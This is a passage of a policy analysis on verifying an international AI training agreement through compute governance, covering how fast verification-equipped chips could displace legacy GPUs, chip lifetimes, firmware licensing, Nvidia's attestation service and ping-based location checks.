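Nvidia has replaced its main generation of AI chips twice in recent years, and the formula can be tested on both transitions. In this test, the new generation represents chips with verification features, and all earlier generations represent legacy chips.

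The first replacement began around the end of 2022, when Hopper chips such as the H100 started to arrive in quantity. In an older dataset covering only Nvidia, Epoch AI estimates that earlier generations fell from nearly all of Nvidia's computing power at the end of 2022 to 68% a year later and 23% at the end of 2024. With the actual growth of Nvidia's stock, the formula gives 60% and 22%. The first figure is too low because Nvidia kept selling older chips, and Hoppers made up only about 80% of the computing power added in 2023.

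The second replacement began with the first Blackwell sales in the last quarter of 2024. In Epoch AI's newer database, the stock of Nvidia chips grew from about 3.5 million H100-equivalents just before then to 11.3 million by late 2025. If all the new chips had been Blackwells, older chips would have made up 31% of the total. They made up 43%, because Blackwells again accounted for only about 80% of the added computing power.

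The two cases agree well, but they are a small sample from one company. They suggest that *f* would be around 80% in the first year even if the maker fully intended to switch. At *G* = 2.5, the legacy share after one year would then be 52% instead of 40%. If every new chip had the features after that, the effect would be the same as starting about three and a half months later. A ban on selling the older types after a fixed date could avoid much of this delay, although buyers might order more of them before the deadline.

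In both cases customers wanted the new chips because they were faster. Verification features wouldn't give most buyers a similar reason to upgrade. The best way to get these features adopted quickly is probably to build them into a generation that buyers want anyway, so that nobody can get the same performance without them.

### Published timelines

The formula starts when suitable chips go on sale, so it leaves out the time needed to develop them. CNAS estimates, in a figure Ansari repeats, that it would take 18 months to four years to develop a hardened security module that checks a chip's firmware and, where required, its licence to operate. CNAS considers hardware security the main technical difficulty, because current chips already have some of the other parts and the remaining gaps seem possible to close with moderate effort.

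Ansari also attributes to CNAS the estimate that the chips would take a further four years to become sufficiently widespread, and puts the whole process at six to eight years or more. By the formula, four years would reduce the legacy share to 20% at *G* = 1.5 and to 2.6% at *G* = 2.5, which is a demanding standard for "sufficiently widespread". If the phrase means a legacy share of 10%, four years is right for a stock that grows by a factor of about 1.8 a year.

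Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, is more hopeful about the short term. Under offline licensing, chips stop working without a valid licence, and the paper describes a version that a chip maker could deliver as a firmware update. Petrie roughly estimates that a proof of concept would take three months and a more robust version six, and thinks that in the best case both new and already sold chips could have the update within 12 months. A more secure hardware version would follow in new chips after two to four years.

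Petrie also uses the CNAS study's estimate of two to four years, so most of the published dates for hardware depend on a single estimate from early 2024. Petrie's firmware estimate is separate, but it depends on chip design details that manufacturers have not disclosed.

A firmware update could also reduce the legacy share. If it gave half of the old chips the features an agreement needed, the legacy share would be half as large at every later date. Without the update, the same reduction would take about nine months at *G* = 2.5 and 20 months at *G* = 1.5, so updates become more valuable as growth slows.

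The next table combines the CNAS development times with the formula, assuming that the leading firms start work on the features at the end of 2026 and that all new chips carry them once those features are ready.

| Growth of the stock | 10% legacy share if development takes 18 months | 10% legacy share if development takes 4 years |
|---|---|---|
| *G* = 3 | Mid-2030 | Early 2033 |
| *G* = 2.5 | End of 2030 | Mid-2033 |
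| *G* = 1.5 | Early 2034 | Second half of 2036 |
| Four years of deployment, whatever the growth | Mid-2032 | End of 2034 |

Ansari compares such dates with how long governments will be able to require features in new chips. They can do so only while a few companies in a few countries make nearly all the advanced ones. Ansari expects this leverage to have eroded by about 2032 in a pessimistic scenario and by about 2036 in an optimistic one, as more countries learn to make advanced chips and developers get better at training models across scattered sites. Ansari concludes that the timetable leaves "essentially no margin for delay".

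By the dates in the table, an agreement would meet the pessimistic deadline only if development were fast and the stock kept growing at about its present rate. It would meet the optimistic deadline unless development and growth were both slow. However, the deadlines are scenarios that Ansari does not derive from a model. The assessments of China's chip industry that Ansari cites range from "generations behind" to approaching parity with recent Western designs, and they would support very different dates.

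In the formula, the window closes when *f* begins to fall. If every new chip had the features until 2032 and makers outside the agreement then took a fifth of the market, the legacy share would stop shrinking and rise towards 20%. Cutting the legacy share to 10% just before the window closes would therefore achieve little unless the parties could also persuade the new makers to join.

### How delay enlarges the legacy stock

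If the features arrive a year late, the legacy share reaches 10% a year late, assuming the same growth, but the amount of legacy computing power is *G* times as large because everything sold during that year lacks the features. *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, an online essay, similarly argues that older AI hardware becomes harder to replace or retrofit as makers produce more of it.

The table applies this to a stock of about 50 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026. The multiple in each cell is *G* raised to the number of years of development.

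| Development time | *G* = 1.5 | *G* = 2.5 | *G* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 1.8× (92 million) | 4.0× (200 million) | 5.2× (260 million) |
| 2 years | 2.3× (110 million) | 6.3× (310 million) | 9× (450 million) |
| 4 years | 5.1× (250 million) | 39× (2 billion) | 81× (4 billion) |

At *G* = 2.5, four years of development would leave a legacy stock 39 times as large as all the AI computing power that existed at the end of 2026. Five years after that, the legacy share would be down to 1%, but the stock itself would be just as large. The largest figures in the table assume the spending growth that looked doubtful above, but even at *G* = 1.5, four years of development would multiply the legacy stock by five.

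Short delays also matter. At *G* = 2.5, the stock grows by about 8% a month. At the end of 2026, that is roughly 4 million H100-equivalents a month, about as much computing power as all the TPUs Google owned a year earlier.

By the end of 2023, just before the CNAS study appeared, Nvidia and Google had sold about 1.6 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's database, which covers only the last two years of that period. Allowing for older chips and other makers, the world stock has since grown roughly 25- to 30-fold, to about 50 million. If the leading firms had started adding verification features at once and finished in 18 months, the legacy stock would have stopped growing in mid-2025 at about 12.6 million H100-equivalents, about a quarter of today's total. Instead, practically all of today's stock counts as legacy for an agreement on training.

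One way to reduce the harm from delay without faster engineering is to install verification features before anyone has agreed on how to use them. CNAS points out that governments could require the features in new chips and leave them unused until needed. The old stock's share could then begin to shrink during the negotiations, which may themselves take years.

The second is to accept an imperfect version early. CNAS proposes making chips tamper-evident first, so that trying to open one leaves a permanent trace for inspectors to find, and fully tamper-proof only in later generations. At *G* = 2.5, the legacy stock would be about ten times smaller with a usable version after 18 months than with a better one after four years. This advantage would disappear if the parties later decided that the first version was not good enough, because every chip with it would then become a legacy chip. Early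 versions should therefore let makers add rules and fix flaws through firmware updates. Updates could not strengthen a weak enclosure, however, so inspectors might have to keep visiting the sites that use the first version.

### What a freeze on chip production would do

Dilution depends on a continued supply of new chips. If an agreement stopped the production of AI chips, the legacy share would stay where it was. A freeze that began before chips with verification features went on sale would leave the share at 100%. At *G* = 2.5, a freeze that began two years after those features became standard would leave it at 16%. After a freeze, only changes to the old chips could reduce the share, such as updating, monitoring or removing them, or letting them wear out.

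A freeze on chip production would stop the legacy stock from growing, and it would probably be easier to check than what chips compute. According to an earlier review cited by Ansari, satellite images and electricity data can show whether a chip factory has shut down. But the strictest agreements, which require the most confidence that no one is training a forbidden model, are also the most likely to restrict production, so dilution is the least useful of the five responses for them.

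The parties could combine the two by stopping production only until the features were ready. If development takes four years and the stock grows 2.5-fold a year whenever factories are running, the legacy share reaches 10% six and a half years from now with or without the freeze. The legacy stock, however, is 50 million H100-equivalents with the freeze and 2 billion without it. The growth assumption favors the freeze, because factories left idle for four years would be unlikely to resume at full speed. The industry would also resist, since the freeze would interrupt a business in which companies invest close to $1 trillion a year. But the freeze would give chip makers a strong reason to finish the features quickly.

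A milder rule would ban only new chips without the features. The basic formula assumes this condition, with *f* at 100%, and the rule would not slow growth as long as makers could meet demand with compliant chips. Many agreements might also limit the growth of computing power. If they held it to 20% a year, dilution would take more than twelve and a half years to reduce the legacy share to 10%. Most of today's chips would probably have failed or been retired by then, so under a tight limit, how long the old chips last matters more than the supply of new ones.

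## How long existing chips stay in use

If an agreement slowed the supply of new chips, legacy chips would lose their share of the world's computing power mainly by going out of use. Published estimates of how long that takes range from one to nine years, largely because people use the word "lifetime" for three different things.

- Accounting life is the period over which a company spreads a chip's cost in its accounts. The company chooses it in advance.
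- Economic life lasts for as long as the owner gains more from running the chip than from switching it off.
- Physical life ends when the chip breaks and nobody can repair it, or nobody thinks it worth repairing.

How long a chip physically works matters most to an agreement, because a chip that its owner has written off or unplugged can still be used to train a forbidden model. How long a chip is economical to run affects when it leaves the large data centres where inspectors can easily find it.

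### What company accounts reveal

In an example from Rajgopal's *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (2026), a company that buys a $40,000 chip and gives it a four-year accounting life records a cost of $10,000 a year. With an eight-year life, the annual cost halves and reported profit rises, although nothing real has changed.

The large cloud companies now depreciate servers over five or six years, up from three or four, according to Cooper (2026), *Hyperscaler depreciation*. Microsoft and Alphabet use six years, according to a Chinese press article from June 2026, 李's *AI支出热潮是否正在埋下“贬值定时炸弹”？*. In January 2025, Meta raised its estimate from five years to five and a half, which reduced its depreciation for the year by $2.92 billion, according to Hudson Labs' *Meta's Server Useful Life Went 4 to 5 to 5.5 Years*. The same month, Amazon cut its estimate for some equipment from six years back to five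 because AI technology was developing faster. It also took a charge of about $920 million for equipment it had decided to retire early.

In late 2025 the investor Michael Burry accused these companies of inflating their profits, estimating that they would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Cooper is not persuaded, because companies can reasonably plan to keep the same chip for different periods. A company that sells its chips after three years should also subtract the expected resale price before calculating depreciation. Estimates that are too long eventually show up as charges like Amazon's. The argument continued in November 2026, when Microsoft's chief executive said that software can keep old hardware productive for longer. Rajgopal replies that even if old chips work perfectly well, that doesn't prove that the accounting is right or that the investment pays.

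Some critics also define economic life more strictly. Under the definition reported in Fortune (2026), a chip is obsolete once its revenue no longer covers its running costs, its purchase price and the cost of the capital tied up in it. That is a sensible test of whether the chip was worth buying, but an owner deciding whether to switch it off has already spent the purchase money and only needs to compare revenue with running costs. A chip can therefore be a bad investment after three years and still be worth running after eight, so if Burry is right, shareholders will lose money but the chips will keep working.

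### Interruptions and dead chips

The most widely quoted failure rate for AI chips is 9% a year. It comes from Meta's account of training its Llama 3 model in 2024 on 16,384 H100s. In 54 days the run stopped unexpectedly 419 times. Faulty GPUs caused 148 of the stops and faults in the GPUs' memory caused 72, which makes 220 in all. The annual rate is

(220 ÷ 16,384) × (365 ÷ 54) ≈ 9%.

A news agency report carried by SpaceDaily calls this figure an annual failure rate, and an analysis reported by TrendForce extends it to 27% over three years. But as Zeoli (2026) points out in *How Long Does a GPU Last?*, Meta was counting interruptions, not chips it had to replace. A single fault in a run of this kind can stop all the chips, including the thousands working normally.

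Most faults leave the chip usable. When an H100 detects a memory error that it cannot correct, it can end the affected job and stop using that part of the memory. After a reset, it replaces the faulty row of memory with a spare. Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025) report in *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* that operators of Delta, an American research supercomputer, let other jobs on the affected machine finish, then reboot it and run a health check. The operators replace the GPU only if the machine fails the check.

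The share of failures that a restart can fix varies widely. *Leto* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2026) cites 22.7% across 19 large training jobs at ByteDance and 73% in a study of 256 GPUs. The remaining failures needed more, such as a reset, a repair or a replacement part, so not all of them meant a dead chip.

A few bad machines can also cause many interruptions. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent Meta run on about 32,000 GPUs, in which seven machines caused 37 interruptions from numerical errors. The run had 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers. With eight GPUs to a server, that is about 10 a year per 100 GPUs, compared with 17 for Llama 3. GPU faults caused three to five of those 10, depending on how many of the faults listed under connected devices were really GPU faults.

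The improvement on 9% may partly reflect Meta's quicker removal of misbehaving GPUs, since a removed GPU can't interrupt the run again. Salpekar and colleagues report a failure every 18 minutes in runs on 100,000 GPUs, or about 29 a year per 100 GPUs. Interruption rates seem to depend on the size and organisation of a run at least as much as on the chips, so they are a poor way to predict how many chips will survive.

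### Evidence from replacements

Counts of replaced chips are much better evidence, but few operators publish them. Zeoli uses figures from Delta, where operators replaced four of 448 A100s in 895 days (an annual rate of 0.36%) and two of 608 H100s in 146 days (an annual rate of 0.82%).

The H100 rate is very uncertain because it rests on two replacements in less than five months, which is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.1% to 3%. Delta also uses its chips less heavily than a commercial cluster would. Cui and colleagues found that its A100s were busy about half the time and its H100s, which were still new, about a fifth. H100s may age worse than A100s. A study cited by Kim and colleagues found uncorrectable memory errors 3.2 times as often on each H100 as on each A100, though the H100 has more than twice as much memory. No comparable replacement data seem to be public for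 Blackwell, which accounts for more computing power than any other chip family.

Older supercomputers provide a longer record. Goedecke's *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years* looks at Titan, which ran at Oak Ridge National Laboratory from 2012 to 2019. In the best-cooled third of its cabinets, over 95% of GPUs survived three years. After six years, the survival rate was above 90% in the coolest positions (an average loss of less than 2% a year) and just over 60% in the warmest (about 8% a year). Most of the losses came after the third year. Cooling evidently makes a large difference, and failures can become more common with age.

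*ReviveMoE* (2026) cites a far higher figure, a hardware failure rate of 2 to 5% a month on IBM's AI clusters. Many of the failures required repair by the vendor. If each failure had meant losing a chip, IBM would have lost between a fifth and nearly half of its chips every year. Repairs presumably brought much of this hardware back into service, and some of the failures may have been in other parts of the servers. The figure is most useful as a warning of how quickly a cluster might shrink without its vendor's help.

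The shortest estimates of chip lifespan have the weakest support. Princeton CITP's *Lifespan of AI Chips* puts useful life at one to three years and cites an unnamed Google architect. Goedecke traced the architect's remark to an anonymous investor's social media post, which probably quoted a paid interview. But Google has said publicly that it has eight-year-old TPUs running at full utilisation.

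### How many chips survive

If a fraction *d* of chips is lost each year, (1 − *d*)ᵗ of them remain after *t* years. At 9% a year, 62% (0.91⁵) remain after five years, and half are gone after about seven years (ln 0.5 ÷ ln 0.91). The 27% figure for three years comes from adding up the annual rate, but the correct figure is 25%, because each year's failures come out of a smaller stock.

| Lost each year | Left after 3 years | Left after 5 years | Left after 10 years | Half gone after |
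|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (close to Delta's H100s) | 97% | 95% | 90% | 69 years |
| 3% (the most that Delta's H100 data plausibly allow) | 91% | 86% | 74% | 23 years |
| 9% (Llama 3, if every GPU fault had killed a chip) | 75% | 62% | 39% | 7 years |
| 20% (IBM's lower figure, with no repairs) | 51% | 33% | 11% | 3 years |

The formula assumes a constant failure rate, which did not hold for Titan, so half of a fleet is unlikely to still be running after 69 years. For the first five years, though, an annual failure rate of 1 to 3% seems most reasonable for well-cooled chips with normal repairs, and 9% is a cautious upper figure for planning.

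Even if 9% of chips fail each year, failures do little to protect an agreement. Suppose a state hides 100,000 H100s, enough to complete a run of 10²⁷ operations in 145 days. After five years, about 62,000 would still work, and the same run would take 232 days. If the agreement fixed the world's total computing power and allowed new chips only as replacements for failed ones, legacy chips' share of that total would equal the fraction of them still working. That share would take 24 years to fall to 10%.

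### Why owners keep old generations running

Chips are usually retired because something better is available. Oak Ridge could have kept running its Titan supercomputer, but preferred to put its money and staff into a newer machine. Zeoli lists how long cloud companies offered older Nvidia chips: the K80 for about seven years after its launch, the V100 for eight on Microsoft's Azure and the P100 for nine on Google Cloud. These figures count from each model's launch, and most individual chips were younger. Nvidia made the A100 from 2020 to 2024, so if a cloud company withdrew it nine years after launch, the last ones made would have been in use for about five years.

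The A100 shows how far a chip's economic life can extend beyond its accounting life. Amazon's cloud business charged $4.10 an hour for one in 2020. By 2026 the rent was $1.02 to $1.58 an hour, and running the chip cost about $0.40 an hour, nearly all of it for space in a data centre rather than power. If rents kept falling by 18% a year, as they have since 2020, they would take another five to seven years to fall to today's running cost. The cloud company CoreWeave signed a contract in August 2026 to supply A100s until 2029. Amazon's cloud chief said in February 2026 that the company had never retired an A100 server.

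Mentions in research papers are a rough check on how quickly interest in old chips fades. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) projects that mentions of the A100 will be flat in 2026, while mentions of the V100, released three years before the A100, will fall by 34%.

Whether an owner keeps old chips depends largely on whether electricity or chips are in short supply. If electricity is scarce, new chips have to replace old ones. By Goedecke's figures, a B100 uses twice as much power as an A100 and does five times as much work, so replacing A100s yields 2.5 times as much work from the same power supply. If chips are scarce, switching off an old one leaves its power and space unused, so the owner does better to run old and new chips together.

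CNAS's *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026) finds that the main constraint moved from power to chip production in 2026. It forecasts that the chip shortage will last at least until the end of the year, and the head of one memory maker thinks the memory shortage could continue until 2030. Meta has extended the planned life of some older data centres because it cannot buy new servers fast enough.

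CNAS also found that renting an H100 cost more in May 2026 than it had several years earlier, although computing normally becomes cheaper every year. Zeoli's figures instead show a long-run fall, from more than $8 an hour in the summer of 2023 to $2.75 in September 2026. The two may be using different kinds of contract or different starting dates. Both report that demand has recently pushed rents up. By Zeoli's figures, the price of a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, or 38% in five months, for a chip that was already three years old. This is strong evidence that most H100 owners have no reason to retire their chips yet.

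### Where retired chips go

An owner who no longer wants a chip can sell it, move it to another site, store it or scrap it. An analyst quoted by SpaceDaily warned that chips lose 85 to 90% of their market value within three to four years. That would be a danger for an agreement because it makes large amounts of computing power cheap, though investors would see it as a sign of a short life. Zeoli puts the cost of an H100 in 2023 at $40,000, including its share of the server and network. At that price, 100,000 of them cost $4 billion, and after an 85 to 90% fall they would cost $400 to $600 million.

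Buying large numbers of used AI chips discreetly would be hard at present. Rajgopal says the market for them is thin, and few large owners have a reason to sell while rental prices are high. The market could grow around 2028 and 2029, when H100s bought in 2023 reach the end of their five- or six-year accounting lives. Retired chips would probably go to places with cheap power and spare buildings, or to buyers who cannot get new chips. China's black market shows that such buyers will pay for restricted chips, so a registry should track each chip through resale and export.

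Storage is the hardest outcome to interpret, because an owner might keep old chips as spares, to sell if prices rise, or to use after leaving the agreement. Chips in a dry warehouse also avoid most of the heat and wear that age chips in use, so they could outlast the ones that inspectors monitor.

### The draft treaty's "few years"

The website of the book If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies publishes a draft treaty with a commentary. According to the commentary, selling chips to a member state has only a fairly short-term effect on that state's ability to develop AI, because the life cycle of a chip is "typically only a few years". The draft's rules are therefore less strict for sales of chips than for sales of the machines that make them.

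AI chips usually stay in use for leading-edge training for a few years. Epoch AI measured the time from a chip's release to the last time anyone used it to train one of the ten largest models of the day. For five chip designs, starting with the V100, the median was 3.9 years and the range was 2.3 to 4.5. These chips fell out of use for the largest models because newer chips made larger training runs possible. Under a treaty that stops the largest training runs from growing, old chips would not fall out of use for this reason.

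The commentary's estimate of "a few years" is too low if it refers to when chips stop working. The cloud companies' experience suggests that a chip model can stay in use for seven years or more, and the replacement data suggest that most individual chips would still run at that age if maintained. A state that joined the treaty, bought chips and then withdrew could use them for much of the following decade. Manufacturing equipment is still the greater concern, as the commentary says, because a factory can go on producing new chips for many years. The low estimate would matter most if negotiators relied on wear to take unmonitored chips out of use.

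### How an agreement would change lifetimes

All of this evidence comes from a period when owners could expect better chips every year or two. A production freeze would remove that prospect. The present shortage has already raised rents and delayed retirements even though chip production is still growing fast, so a freeze would probably have a larger effect. Owners would strip dead servers for parts and repair chips that they now discard. They could also run chips cooler, which Titan's record suggests would extend their lives considerably. The commentary discusses a ban on new AI chips as a fallback in case monitoring production proves infeasible. Under such a ban, "a few years" would be an even less accurate estimate of how long existing chips would last.

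Limits on how people may use chips would shorten the time existing chips stay in use. If an agreement banned much of the training that companies now pay for, demand for chips and rental prices could fall, and owners would switch off their least efficient chips first. More of these chips would then end up in storage or on the used market, where they would be harder to monitor.

The parties could shorten the chips' physical lives by withholding spare parts, repairs and software support. Judging by IBM's failure rates, this might work quite quickly on a large cluster. At 2% a month without repairs, half the hardware would be gone in about three years. In practice the hardware would last longer, because owners could buy ordinary parts such as power supplies elsewhere and take the rest from failed machines. Ending software support is a weaker measure. Nvidia dropped support for the V100's generation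 in its main programming software in August 2025, but owners can keep using older versions, and someone repeating a known training method may not need the new ones.

Withholding support from all chip owners would also harm those who comply, and it would block firmware updates that might add verification features. It would be better to support only registered chips whose owners accept monitoring. Unregistered chips would then wear out faster than registered ones. Owners could still smuggle parts, but they would need a steady supply for as long as they ran a hidden cluster.

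Failure rates would matter for record-keeping too, because an owner could report working chips as dead and move them elsewhere. In a fleet of one million H100s, a true failure rate of 1% a year means 10,000 dead chips. If inspectors thought 9% was normal, the owner could report 90,000 dead chips and hide 80,000 working ones, which could perform 10²⁷ operations in about six months. Inspectors should insist on seeing every dead chip and checking its serial number before removing it from the registry.

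## Adding checks through software and firmware updates

Most existing chips could run for years, so an agreement that can't wait for them to wear out might rely on manufacturers to add checks by sending owners new firmware or software. An update could make a chip report which firmware it runs, help show roughly where it is, or stop working without a current licence. None of these checks would show whether a chip is training a forbidden model. Researchers have developed them mainly to enforce US export controls, and they suit that purpose much better than a treaty between rivals.

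### How a firmware licence would work

Petrie gives a full design for offline licensing on existing chips. A regulator issues a licence, a small file that identifies the chip it covers and contains a licence serial number and the number of clock cycles (ticks of the chip's internal clock) it allows. The regulator signs the file with a private key. The firmware contains the matching public key, so the chip can detect a forged licence.

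1. When the chip starts, it confirms that the manufacturer signed its firmware. The firmware then looks in the chip's memory for a licence.
2. The firmware accepts a licence only if the signature is valid, the chip's identity matches, the allowance makes sense (it can't be negative, for example) and the serial number is higher than that of any licence already used.
3. If it finds no valid licence, the chip sends an error message asking for one and refuses to compute.
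4. If it finds one, it records the serial number so that nobody can use the licence again, and adds the allowance to a meter.
5. The meter counts down while the chip runs. When it reaches zero, the chip halts and looks for another licence.

Petrie's example licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles. An H100 runs at roughly 1.8 billion cycles a second, so the licence would last a little over six days. Owners could load several licences in advance to avoid interruptions, and the chip would not need a network connection.

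Petrie meters clock cycles because every AI chip can count them and they closely follow the time a chip is in use. But cycles pass at the same rate whether the chip is training a model or serving one, so the count can't distinguish the two. The licence would let a regulator switch chips off, but the regulator would need another source of information to know when it should. If inspectors found that chips were missing from a site, the regulator could stop issuing licences for them, and the chips would soon be useless.

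### The hardware a licence needs

The chip must already have secure boot and rollback protection for the design to work. It also needs memory that its owner can't easily rewrite, to store a record of used licences and a unique identity. Without that identity, one licence could work on thousands of chips. Petrie considers attestation, duplicate meters and tamper-evident packaging useful but less important.

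Nvidia's product brief for one version of the H100 says that a security device checks the GPU's firmware before the GPU starts and provides rollback protection. Petrie reasons that the chip must therefore have secure memory to store the lowest permitted version number, and so appears to have everything essential. This is an inference from a short public document, and nobody outside Nvidia seems to have tested it. The brief also does not say how much of the secure memory is free.

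The amount of free memory limits how short each licence can be. Petrie suggests recording used licences in fuses, which a chip can blow but never restore, and guesses that a chip might have tens or hundreds to spare. If it has 100 and each licence uses one, each licence must cover about 36 days for the fuses to last ten years. With 30 fuses, each licence would have to cover about four months. Restarts would use up the fuses faster, because a chip that loses power also loses the rest of its current licence and must use another.

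Long licences weaken the regulator's control. If 100,000 H100s had just started 36-day licences when the regulator stopped issuing new ones, they could still perform about 2.5 × 10²⁶ operations at the training rate used earlier. With four saved licences per chip, they could reach 10²⁷. To prevent stockpiling, Petrie proposes that owners prove their chips have used their old licences before the regulator issues more.

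Another version of the design does not need to store used licences. Each time the chip starts, it generates a request containing a random number, and it runs only after the regulator signs that request. Old approvals therefore cannot be reused, but the owner has to exchange a message with the regulator after every restart.

### Progress since 2024

Petrie bases the estimates of three to six months' development partly on Nvidia's 2021 restrictions on cryptocurrency mining with some of its graphics cards. Petrie thinks a licence would probably be simpler, because the firmware would not have to recognise what kind of work the chip was doing.

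More than two years later, no manufacturer appears to have released such a licence for AI chips or published a test of one. Nvidia stated in December 2025 that its GPUs had no kill switches, which means none of them had such a licence then. The estimates remain untested, so negotiators should allow more than six months. Nvidia has meanwhile built Fleet Intelligence, which can read information from GPUs but cannot change their settings or stop them.

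### Attestation in Fleet Intelligence

Attestation could show that a chip has installed an update. In Fleet Intelligence, a program on the server collects measurements signed by the GPU, and Nvidia's service compares them with expected values. These measurements are usually hashes, short codes that change if any part of the firmware changes, and Nvidia generates the expected values when it builds the firmware. The signature's credibility depends on Nvidia's root of trust, the underlying keys and hardware. Nvidia says the check runs daily or whenever the operator requests it, and the result appears on the operator's dashboard.

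The operator currently receives the results and could pass on only the good ones. Under an agreement, the results would at least need to go directly to the verifier. The verifier should also send a fresh random number for the GPU to include in each signed report, so that the operator can't submit an old report again.

Petrie based the design on the H100's documentation, but Fleet Intelligence does not offer attestation on the H100's generation of chips. The service's attestation uses Nvidia's confidential computing, which the H100 also supports, so Nvidia may be able to extend attestation to that generation. Until then, the verifier would need another way to confirm that an H100 had installed the update.

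Installation remains voluntary for most owners. Nvidia launched the service as opt-in software. On 30 November 2026, it announced that it would require "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use it, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026). Nvidia gave no start date, according to *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (Voltgrid News, 2026). The requirement does not apply to American operators or to companies abroad that run chips only for themselves.

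Nvidia says the service monitors more than 100,000 GPUs. That is about 1% of the 9.4 million data-centre GPUs it had sold by late 2025, and a smaller share of the total it has sold to date. An operator can also leave the agent off some servers. A verifier could detect this only by comparing the service's list with a census.

### Finding a chip from signal delay

Fleet Intelligence also helps check where chips are. It uses server data and communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Researchers call the delay method ping-based or delay-based location verification.

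A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends a random number to the chip. The chip signs it with its secret key and sends it back. If the reply arrives after a time *t*, and signals travel at a speed *v*, the chip can be no farther away than

*d* = *v* × *t* ÷ 2.

Suppose a landmark in Singapore receives a chip's reply 5 milliseconds after sending a request. No signal can travel faster than light in a vacuum, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond. The round trip was therefore at most 1,500 kilometres, and the chip is within 750 kilometres. Light in optical fibre covers only about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, which reduces the limit to about 500 kilometres. The chip cannot be in China, because even Hainan, in the country's far south, is nearly 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, and a reply from there would take at least about 13 milliseconds.

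An owner can delay a reply to make the chip seem farther away, but can't make the signal arrive early. This is why the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Location Verification for AI Chips* describes the method as harder to fake than satellite positioning, although much less precise. The result is reliable only if the chip's key stays secret, because another device near the landmark could answer with a stolen copy.

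The time the chip takes to sign also counts towards the delay. Each extra millisecond adds 100 kilometres to the radius if the calculation uses the speed of a signal in fibre. Voltgrid News reports an estimated accuracy of about 20 miles (32 kilometres) at best, a distance that a signal covers in both directions in a third of a millisecond. That accuracy is usually enough to identify the country a chip is in, but not always, since only a narrow strait separates Singapore from Johor in Malaysia. It is not enough to show that a chip is in the building named in a registry.

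Checking the location of old chips might not require new hardware. IAPS finds that a software-only version looks feasible and relatively cheap in the near future. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that real-time tracking is not feasible at scale and that a chip's location reveals little without context. For example, a GPU in Singapore might be serving an American company's customers or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. The objection about scale looks weaker now that Nvidia monitors more than 100,000 GPUs, although their operators have so far cooperated. The objection about context still applies, and it matters more for an agreement on training than for export controls.

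### CSET's comparison with inspections

*Tracking AI Chips* (September 2026), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), is the most thorough comparison of ways to check a chip's location. It assesses whether outsiders can verify each method's result and whether the method is accurate, secure and repeatable. The methods included having owners mail chips to an inspector, inspecting sites by video, and using inventory software, satellite positioning or the layout of the surrounding network. Only physical inspections and ping-based checks met all four criteria.

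*Should We Track AI Chips?*, Tavenner's interview with a co-author of the report, covers the next step, a cost comparison. The team simulated more than 10 million scenarios and estimated what the two methods would cost in each and how many diverted chips they would detect. Inspections did not detect more diverted chips per dollar than the other method in any scenario.

The 10 million scenarios vary the team's own assumptions, so they are not independent evidence from the field. The result is still plausible because checking another chip costs very little once the landmarks exist, while inspectors have to travel to every site. Pings can also cover every connected chip each day, whereas inspectors in a census would see only a sample.

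Chips detected per dollar is a sensible measure for an export-control agency that wants good leads from a small budget. The parties to a treaty would care more about how many chips a determined state could hide. A state could disconnect its chips and move them, and the landmarks would then receive no answer. That alone would be weak evidence of hiding, because chips often go offline for innocent reasons. A fleet of one million GPUs would have roughly 300 to 500 interruptions a day at the rates of the two Meta training runs described earlier, and some would take a whole server offline.

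The parties would need a rule for chips that do not respond to location pings. For example, an owner could be required to show inspectors any chip that has not responded for a week. CSET also wants physical inspections to follow up leads from the pings. It warns that location verification has significant shortcomings that have received too little attention, and considers it useful mainly for generating leads and raising smugglers' costs.

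CSET recommends that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that enforces export controls, let companies choose their own method at first and mandate one only after a trial. Under CSET's proposal, a single body would be responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after several resales. A third party certified by BIS would run the landmarks, since chip makers would have a conflict of interest.

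### Getting an update onto chips already in use

Manufacturers could ship new chips with the licensing firmware installed and rollback protection set, but they have to persuade or compel owners of chips already sold to install the firmware.

Before signing the update, the manufacturer should let outside experts review and attack it. Petrie recommends people with no ties to the chip makers, who might prefer a cheap version that disturbs their customers as little as possible. A mistake at this stage could be hard to undo, because a chip will run any signed firmware whose version number is at or above its stored minimum. An owner who obtained one flawed release could therefore keep using it indefinitely by refusing later ones. Petrie also proposes paying researchers who find flaws and report them privately.

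Petrie suggests three ways to get owners to install the update: a legal requirement, easier approval of future chip purchases, and the warranty. Nvidia's new policy adds a fourth, official partner status. Cloud providers must join the monitoring programme to qualify for it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*.

| Pressure to install | Owners it could reach | Owners it would probably miss |
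|---|---|---|
| Legal requirement | Companies within the government's jurisdiction | Companies elsewhere, and holders of smuggled chips |
| Approval of future purchases | Companies that want more chips from the same maker | Companies that already cannot buy them |
| Warranty | Owners whose chips are still under warranty | Owners of older, resold or smuggled chips |
| Partner status | Cloud companies that need the maker's support | Companies and states that run chips for their own use |

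While chips are scarce, access to new ones is probably the most effective of these incentives. An executive at International Computer Concepts, an American company that sells Nvidia systems in Malaysia, told Martin that the company would adopt Fleet Intelligence if this helped its customers get approval for GPUs. But owners of smuggled chips have no warranty to lose and no legal supplier. Compliant owners would therefore install the update first, and it might never be installed on the chips that verifiers worry about most.

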